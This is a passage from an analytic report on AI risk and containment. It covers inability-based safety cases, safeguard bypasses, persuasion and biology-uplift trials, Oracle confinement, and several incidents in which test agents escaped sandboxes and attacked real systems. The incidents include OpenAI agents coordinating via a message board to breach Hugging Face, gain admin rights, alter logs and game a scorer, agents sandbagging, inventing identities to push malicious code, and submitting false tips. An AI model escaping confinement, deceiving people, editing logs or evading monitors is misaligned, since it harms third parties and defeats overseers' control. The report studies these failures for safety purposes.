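People then decided what to do with the discovery. The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready, because current models can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack very quickly. Krazit writes that they almost succeeded. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to October 17, four days before the fixes. These attackers may have heard about the flaws through a leak or found them on their own, as Wiz had. The cybersecurity agencies of the European Union and Britain advised organisations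 to take systems offline, and many websites shut down until they could install the new version.

According to Arghire, "mass activity" began shortly after the release. The danger continued after the fixes because many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

Needing access to the victims' systems was a weak barrier here, because a public web server accepts requests from anyone on the internet. It would have been stronger if the flaw were in software that companies run only on their internal networks. With PHP, most of the protection came from the researchers' choice to report the flaws, two months of secrecy, and how quickly server owners reacted. A less scrupulous person with the same model output could have sold or used it.

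### Arguing that a model is safe because it fails

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 AISI published a template for part of a safety case, set out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024). A developer could use the template, which Goemans and colleagues call an inability argument, to show that a system does not have offensive cyber capabilities.

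The developer first describes the ways a model could cause serious cyber harm, called risk models. For each risk model, it chooses proxy tasks that a model capable of the harm should also be able to do. It then sets the test conditions, runs the tests and reports the results. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it could not cause the harm, because a model that could would have passed.

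The argument that a model is safe because it can't carry out an attack is strongest when the tests are easier than a real attack. A simulated network where the model starts with access and faces no defenders is easier to attack than a real company's, so a model that fails there would almost certainly fail against a real company. A pass is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because it might still fail if it had to break in itself or get past defenders.

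C(*a*), as defined at the start, is everything a model can do with access *a*. If an attack is not in C(*a*) for some very broad *a*, it is not in C(*a*′) for any narrower *a*′. A developer that has established this doesn't need to know what its customers will connect the model to, as long as they stay within *a*. It also wouldn't need a secure sandbox to prevent that particular attack.

It is hard to establish that a model cannot do something. A model that fails ten out of ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate above 3% takes about 100 failures in a row. The computing budget must also be large enough, or a model may fail because it runs out of tokens rather than because it lacks the skill. A model could also fail deliberately. AISI found in 2025 that some models could underperform when told to, though it had no evidence of them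 doing so spontaneously. OpenAI reports that Astra could avoid detection by the company's monitors when instructed to underperform.

Once a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that capability. This may happen well before the developer can demonstrate the capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in Astra. The finding that Astra had them came 25 days later. By then, OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections.

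### When models pass

Some narrower arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability still hold. Astra's failures on Irregular's hardest challenges are evidence that it cannot breach the best-defended targets, and a small model that fails generous tests is probably safe to connect to a network. But for the most capable models, a developer has to argue that people will not get the dangerous help they ask for and that the model will not obtain the access it lacks.

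Some developers restrict who can use a model's full abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a single model in two configurations. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity and biology tasks. It lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners can use. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first and planned to widen access for defenders later.

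This works only if the safeguards hold for everyone else. In its tests of GPT-5.5, AISI needed six hours to develop a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then changed the system, but AISI could not verify the final version. Astra's training has made it harder to manipulate. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of deliberately difficult tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's outer layer of automatic filters should catch some of the remaining 8.5%, but a refusal rate measured on known tricks may not hold for new ones.

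Isolation is meant to stop a model from reaching other systems, but a model that is good at finding flaws may find them in the software that confines it. OpenAI tested this with 22 challenges based on the kinds of program it uses internally, such as those that run code, read files or filter outgoing traffic. Astra got past 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol got past one. Astra defeated four of the five programs that run code but only one of the three traffic filters. OpenAI points out that its security does not depend on any of these programs alone, because further layers surround them. Still, a sandbox that confined GPT-5.6 Sol may not confine Astra, so a developer can't treat the sandbox as a fixed barrier and assess the model's skill separately.

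Developers also rely on evidence that a model will not try to escape. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely difficult tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in September 2026, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's own simulations. A model's restraint in one kind of test evidently does not reliably predict its behaviour in another, and some models have attacked real systems during cyber tests.

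A safety case based on withheld access is therefore harder to maintain than one based on inability. It has to show that no series of steps could take the model from its current access to the access it would need, and a new tool, password, network connection or improvement in the model can quickly invalidate it.

Publishing a model's weights would end restrictions on access to it altogether, and other developers may publish the weights of comparable models. AISI estimated in summer 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. If that gap held, they would match GPT-5.5 by about the end of the year, although AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether they would repeat the latest jump. Restricting a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few months to repair the flaws it finds. PHP's maintainers needed about two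 months, but the owners of outdated servers may take far longer.

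## Experiments with people: harm that needs only a reader

A deployer can withhold all other access and still let a model answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this arrangement as a way to control a system far more intelligent than people. They called a system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" an Oracle AI, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable problems.

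A confined system can still influence the people who read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect confinement, but a skilled enough system might still trick, bribe or blackmail its readers into giving it more control, like the system at a single terminal that Sharkey and colleagues imagined. The paper mentions informal games in which one person played the Oracle and another its supervisor. The Oracle player won release surprisingly often, but both players were human, so the games are weak evidence about AI.

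A confined model can also cause harm through the people who read its output. They may follow dangerous advice, change their minds after a misleading conversation, or rely on work that contains a serious flaw. The ability to find software flaws, as in the cyber tests, also needs only a reader to cause harm. In these cases, the possible harm depends on the reader's access rather than the model's.

### Advice on laboratory work

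The UK AI Security Institute compared two groups of people without a scientific background who wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for work with viruses. One group used frontier models, and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group that used frontier models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

That does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the internet alone and *p*₂ the rate with AI, then

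*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂) = 4.7 × *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁).

A success rate of 10% with the internet alone would rise to 34% with AI, and a rate of 50% would rise to 82%. Either would be a large improvement, but the study measured what people wrote, and a model can write most of a protocol for them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference.

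The trial was less sensitive than planned because few people in either group finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial ended up with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, but it could still have detected an effect as large as AISI's central estimate, a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of finishing. With an effect that large, about 19 of the 77 people with AI should have finished, but only four did. An effect at the bottom of AISI's range, 2.8, would be just within the trial's margin of error.

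The two results are compatible because a protocol is only part of what a person needs. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how a task is done. Novices also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. The people with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often made mistakes about which materials to use.

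A person working alone would face further obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not require participants to combine the steps into a complete project. Outside the trial, suppliers could refuse to sell the materials and laboratories could refuse entry, even if a model gave perfect advice.

The models seemed to help somewhat. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AISI reports from internal studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong's team found no such link on the one task where enough people succeeded to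 check. Keen participants may both consult a model more and work harder, so AISI's correlation does not establish that the extra use helped.

### Developers' judgements and the filter on answers

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and developers consider their successors more dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not reach CB-2, the level at which a model can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic had called the CB-2 judgement much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

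Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not explained what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method would detect a sudden improvement in advance.

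Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records a change to the CB-2 threshold, so judgements from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that much of it comes from labour-intensive exercises with people. The newest automated CB-2 test the group knew of dated from May.

Anthropic's CB-1 judgement is consistent with the laboratory trial. The judgement concerns newer models and people with some technical background, and a developer may reasonably act before a trial proves that its model helps. Such trials take months, so customers are using a later model by the time there is a result.

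Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. If a model could send instructions to automated equipment, the equipment's operator would be an important safeguard, but would have to recognise a dangerous order to stop it.

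For now, the main barrier that developers control is a filter on the model's answers. Such a filter is hard to build without also blocking harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because the filter had stopped too much harmless work. The filter still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and other research that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Organisations that need this help for biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos, and Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it has expanded the programme that vets them.

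Vetting matters because some readers already have what the novices lacked. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development." A trained scientist with a laboratory can tell good advice from bad and act on it, so a trial with novices probably understates what such a person could gain.

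Safeguards have improved, but AISI found ways around those of every system it had tested by late 2025. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get biological requests past one system's safeguards, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports AISI's largest persuasion experiments. Almost 77,000 people each talked with one of 19 models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Both had a larger effect than using a bigger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. AISI also found that small open models trained to persuade could rival much bigger ones,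 so restricting access to the best models would not keep this skill from people who want to use it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments comparing AI with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

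| Human persuader | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Of the participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

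The models' advantage came from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Conversations with more claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was giving them false information.

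The effect extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking with either a model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

Among participants who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Influence that fades within months matters less for an election a year away than for an immediate, irreversible decision, such as sending a payment or giving a model a password.

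The experiments support the objection to Oracles to the extent that they show a text channel is enough to influence people. They don't measure whether a model could talk its supervisor into connecting it to the internet. The researchers paid strangers to chat, and these participants had nothing to lose by changing their opinions, whereas a supervisor has rules to follow and colleagues to ask. But a supervisor may also work with the same model every day, while the conversations in the experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. How far a model could influence someone to act against their professional duty is still unknown.

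### Persuasion needs an audience

AISI's findings on ordinary use are more reassuring. In its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, using a chatbot increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost the same amount as searching the internet did. AISI adds that other studies have found otherwise.

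These results are consistent with the persuasion experiments, where researchers told the models to argue for one side. In the search comparison, people asked the model questions, and nobody had told it what people should believe. So the harm depends heavily on who writes the model's instructions. A deployer can change the instructions in minutes without giving the model any new tool, and users may never see them.

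People also seldom come to a chatbot for a political argument. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finding information, writing and processing documents account for 89.5% of what users ask for in political conversations. Anyone using a model for mass persuasion would have to find an audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messaging platforms can require users to verify their identity. They also note that the number of people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Access therefore still limits mass persuasion, even though a single conversation needs only text. The developer of a widely used chatbot already has an audience, though.

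### Work that other people use

Suppose the librarian asks the sandboxed model to repair the faulty date check and then installs the new code on the live server. The model is still in its sandbox, but its code now runs with the server's access, which includes borrowers' names and addresses. If the code contains a flaw, accidental or deliberate, the sandbox offers no protection from it, and the only remaining checks are those that people or other programs make before the code is installed.

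Sabotaged research can do harm in a similar way. AI companies use models to help with safety research, and if a model secretly spoiled that work, a company might release a later model without the safeguards it needed. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests for such sabotage, which it ran with Anthropic. AISI put four Claude models to work as research agents in 297 simulated scenarios and found no case in which a model began sabotage unprompted.

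AISI also tested what a model does when it takes over a task where sabotage has already begun. This could happen in a company where one model continues another's work.

| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that had been reasoned about openly in the earlier record, in 65% of cases its private reasoning did not match what it told users, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why the rates differ so much. A reviewer who saw only the finished work and the model's description of it would have had little chance of noticing the mismatch.

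Finding no unprompted sabotage is good news, but if the 297 scenarios were a fair sample of real work and each counted as one trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a company that gives its models thousands of research tasks a week could have dozens of them sabotaged. The models could also reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better in the tests than they would in real use.

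Honest mistakes are probably more common than sabotage, and careful review helps with both. But review takes skilled people's time, and saving that time is much of the reason for using a model. Reviewers may also pay less attention as the work grows, as Claude Code users did with permission requests.

### Restricting the answers themselves

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs for an Oracle that could be useful without manipulating its readers. They assumed the worst case, in which the system has unlimited intelligence, has the goal of escaping, and knows an answer that would eventually get it released.

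Their *counterfactual Oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On rare occasions, which it cannot predict, the operators hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. Otherwise they switch the Oracle off, with no reward, before anyone reads the answer. If *I* is 1 when they hide the answer and 0 when they don't, and *S* is a score for accuracy, then the reward is

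*R* = *I* × *S*.

When people do read the answer, *I* is 0, so the Oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Its best strategy is to predict accurately what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

This works only for questions that an automatic system can score later, and the answers can be wrong when publishing a prediction changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated companies whose profits rose when the Oracle predicted high profits. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction made 7.8 when the Oracle predicted 6. The design also depends on the Oracle pursuing only this reward, which developers do not know how to guarantee.

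Even a perfect counterfactual Oracle would not prevent the harm that the biology trials examine. It removes the motive to manipulate a reader, but a reader who wants to make a weapon needs only accurate answers. Preventing this harm requires filtering the questions and answers, or checking who may ask.

The other design, the *low-bandwidth Oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, in the extreme case just yes or no. An answer chosen from a list of 32 carries five bits of information. Two Oracles with 32 answers each can give 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, some of which might be dangerous even if every answer is safe by itself. The operators therefore have to check and reward one Oracle's answer before they consult the next.

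The persuasion experiments offer some support for limiting output, since the models lost their lead over the debaters when their messages were slower and shorter. But a model held to about 50 words every 90 seconds was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so a limit would have to be much stricter to make a model's influence negligible. At five bits per question, a model could hardly persuade anyone or write a dangerous protocol, but it also couldn't do useful work such as writing the library's lending program, explaining a diagnosis or drafting a letter.

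## Incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that models they were testing had acted on other people's computer systems. Nobody had prepared these systems as targets, so the incidents are evidence of how models perform against real defences.

A model can reach systems outside its test in two ways. It may have had more access from the start than its deployer intended, so the harmful act was already one of its contextual capabilities. Or it may have used the access it had to gain more, which makes the act a reachable capability. The table shows which of these happened in each of the six best-documented cases.

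| Case | Access intended | Access in fact | Further access gained | What the model did | Not known to have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | Sandbox with no internet and no contact between runs | Sandbox linked to an internal service that could reach the internet | Internet, Hugging Face's live systems, administrator rights on an OpenAI research cluster | Took credentials, private code and test data | Copied model weights or affected OpenAI's customer data |
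| AISI's agents, July | Open internet | The same | Accounts under false identities | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people | Broken out of the sandbox |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No internet | Open internet | A security company's database | Published a malicious software package | Hidden its actions or worked with other agents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No internet | Open internet | A real company's systems | Downloaded user data and deleted records | The same |
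| An internal Claude model | No internet | Open internet | Accounts of unrelated third parties | Stopped once it concluded they were real | The same |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6, January | No internet | Open internet | Third parties' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task | The same |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work offline broke through OpenAI's controls, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

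The trouble began two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it in an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access at about that time. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents using the message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. When the service broke down on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. Agents reached the internet again within two days of the rebuilt service going online.

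Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere. Failed attempts do little to hinder agents that can keep trying, unless someone notices them.

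Sharing made the agents much more capable than any of them alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board and 700 joined the attack. If 1,200 agents searched independently, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular route, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would find it. With a message board, all of them could then use it. Agents running the same model are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative. But a developer that tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate what a group can reach.

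The agents sought access to pass the test. Within four hours they worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Greenblatt found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among 198 that no model had solved.

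Some agents strayed further from their assignments and began collecting credentials and other access that might be useful to the group. Others read the message board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part. Hugging Face also found that the attacking agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. This restraint probably limited the damage, but it did not stop the break-in, because a shared attack can continue without the agents that refuse.

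Agents given more computing time for reasoning were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI gave some agents far more of it than its customers can buy.

### Whether the weights could have left

After the incident, some commentators demanded that OpenAI prove no copy of the model was running on someone else's computers. In its published account, OpenAI does not report a theft of weights or say whether the agents could have reached any. Its technical report lists credentials for services that manage cloud secrets and identities, but not weights, among the things the agents obtained with their administrator rights on July 19.

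OpenAI locked down the research model's weights by July 23. It then moved them to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps could have been meant to prevent theft, or only to keep OpenAI's own staff from running a model that had misbehaved.

The outside investigation cannot settle the question, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach from its scope. Almost all of the investigation's data also came from July 7 to 13, and the agents became administrators of the research cluster six days later.

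Some commentators think a theft of the weights is unlikely because AI companies usually keep weights on different machines from those that run an agent's commands, and guard them much more closely. What is known about the cluster supports this view. It ran the virtual machines for sandboxes, so the agents would have had to cross at least one more boundary to reach the weights. Commentators who want proof reply that OpenAI also trusted the boundaries the agents did cross, and did not know for a week that the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has not described how it separates the machines that store weights from those that run agents' commands.

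Transfer time alone would not have been an obstacle. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but moving one terabyte during the 11 days between the agents' return to the internet and the alert on July 19 would have taken a steady rate of about one megabyte per second. If the weights became readable only on the last day, it would have taken nearly 12 megabytes per second, which is still ordinary for a data centre. Such a transfer would stand out to anyone monitoring the volume of outgoing data, which OpenAI lists among the changes it has made since.

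The 11 days also give a rough idea of how closely OpenAI was watching. If the daily chance of detection had been 25%, the agents would have had only about a 4% chance of going undetected that long. The daily chance was therefore probably lower, though this is a single case, and people hear less about escapes caught on the first day.

A theft of the weights seems unlikely, but OpenAI has published nothing that rules it out. The company could largely settle the matter by naming the systems from which the weights could be read and publishing a review of their access records, provided those records were kept where the agents could not alter them. Greenblatt reports that agents did change some logs, although not the ones the investigators relied on.

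Agents can also keep their access without taking any weights. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test on July 19, agents running another unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An agent with such an account might start more copies of itself on the company's servers, an internal rogue deployment that a search for missing weights would not detect.

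### Internet access by choice and by mistake

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs on two cyber ranges, in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and ran them without the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs between them. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

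In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, although some of the less serious actions had limited effects. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The malicious code case is the closest thing so far to a field test of whether a model can persuade someone not to do their job properly, but one refusal is little evidence of how the next person would respond.

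AISI found that some runs had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's agents attacked real systems during tests built by an outside partner, which Anthropic had earlier identified as Irregular. The agents were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They attacked the systems while looking for a piece of text they had been told to retrieve. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

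In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September. When it reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

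Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns that included signs that the attack was unauthorised. The internal research model stopped after identifying its targets as real, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance.

In the Mythos 5 case, the agent also needed to pay for something at one point. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency, failed to get any money, and then found a free alternative. A lack of money can therefore block one route to a goal without stopping a model from reaching it, at least when the goal is as cheap as publishing a software package.

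### Other companies and ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude also took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. Misusing a public form requires no hacking, so a model far weaker than Mythos 5 can do it.

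Meta and Google have confirmed similar intrusions during tests, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) covers Meta's case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) covers Google's. The agent at Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency had much of the access it needed before it started.

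### Faulty set-ups or skilled models

Many people blamed the OpenAI incident on careless preparation. Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, called letting the agent get so far "probably slightly reckless in some ways", but was also struck by the agent's ability to combine several weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions the argument that a perfectly configured test would presumably have contained the agent, but objects to treating the incident as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue.

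Anthropic's models got onto the internet because the tests were set up incorrectly, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But an internet connection doesn't normally come with access to a security company's database. Mythos 5 had to use the connection to gain that access itself, and the security company had no part in Anthropic's mistake. These cases therefore involve both a set-up error and a real gain in access by the model.

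AISI knowingly provided the connection in its case. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The agents gained little further access, mainly because people refused to help them. Of the six cases, this one provides the weakest evidence that models can turn narrow access into wide access.

OpenAI's case is the strongest of the six because only its agents had to open the way to the internet themselves, and they did it again after OpenAI had repaired the system. The set-up had defects, including a password shared by many agents and a link to an online service. But OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. A developer cannot reliably know that its sandbox has no flaws, so it should treat anything connected to the sandbox as part of what the model might reach.

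If set-up errors were the only cause, incidents should become rarer as developers correct those errors. If the model's skill also matters, a set-up that is safe today may fail with a better model. OpenAI's contained tests suggest that skill does matter, since GPT-6 Astra got past far more simulated barriers than its predecessor.

### How far the incidents can be generalised

All six cases happened in cyber tests where the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' models normally have. In a test OpenAI later built, adding ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using lessons from the incident, so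 it might do worse against a new kind of attack.

Anthropic found a weakness in the same kind of monitoring. Its new system for reviewing transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic's filters against cyber misuse would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth. Ordinary customers are therefore less exposed than the incidents suggest, while developers are more exposed because they have to test models without safeguards to find out what the models can do.

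Counting incidents does not show how often they happen. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have obtained internet access, and six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, were part of the incidents it found. At AISI, about one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action. That rate is almost 2,000 times as high, but AISI counted less serious actions, gave every agent an open connection and set them all a hard task. Neither figure is a good estimate for an agent that, say, repairs a library's lending program. In the OpenAI case, the 1,200 agents on the message board are those that took part, so the figure does not show what share of all the company's agents did.

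Reviews can also miss incidents. Anthropic overlooked a group of transcripts from runs with internet access in its first search, and found the January incident only in August, while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant. That search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. People could not read that many transcripts, so the result depends on how well one Claude model judges the behaviour of others.

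Most of the public evidence comes from the organisations whose models or tests were at fault. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote the full report that Greenblatt summarises, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, far more than outsiders usually see. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has still not published the agents' instructions, which might help explain why they went so far.

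The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the research model behind most of the attack never went on the market. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and has documented dozens more across the major developers. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents.

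### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections. Under its new rules, high-risk test programs may not reach the internet directly or through another service. Two independent layers of network controls enforce this, so a single flaw should no longer be enough for a model to get out. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, which it says significantly set back its research.

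AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is building network controls that let an agent reach only some destinations, because a test with no connection would be a poor imitation of a real attack. It also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its outside partners must now meet security requirements before they run unreleased models that lack cyber safeguards.

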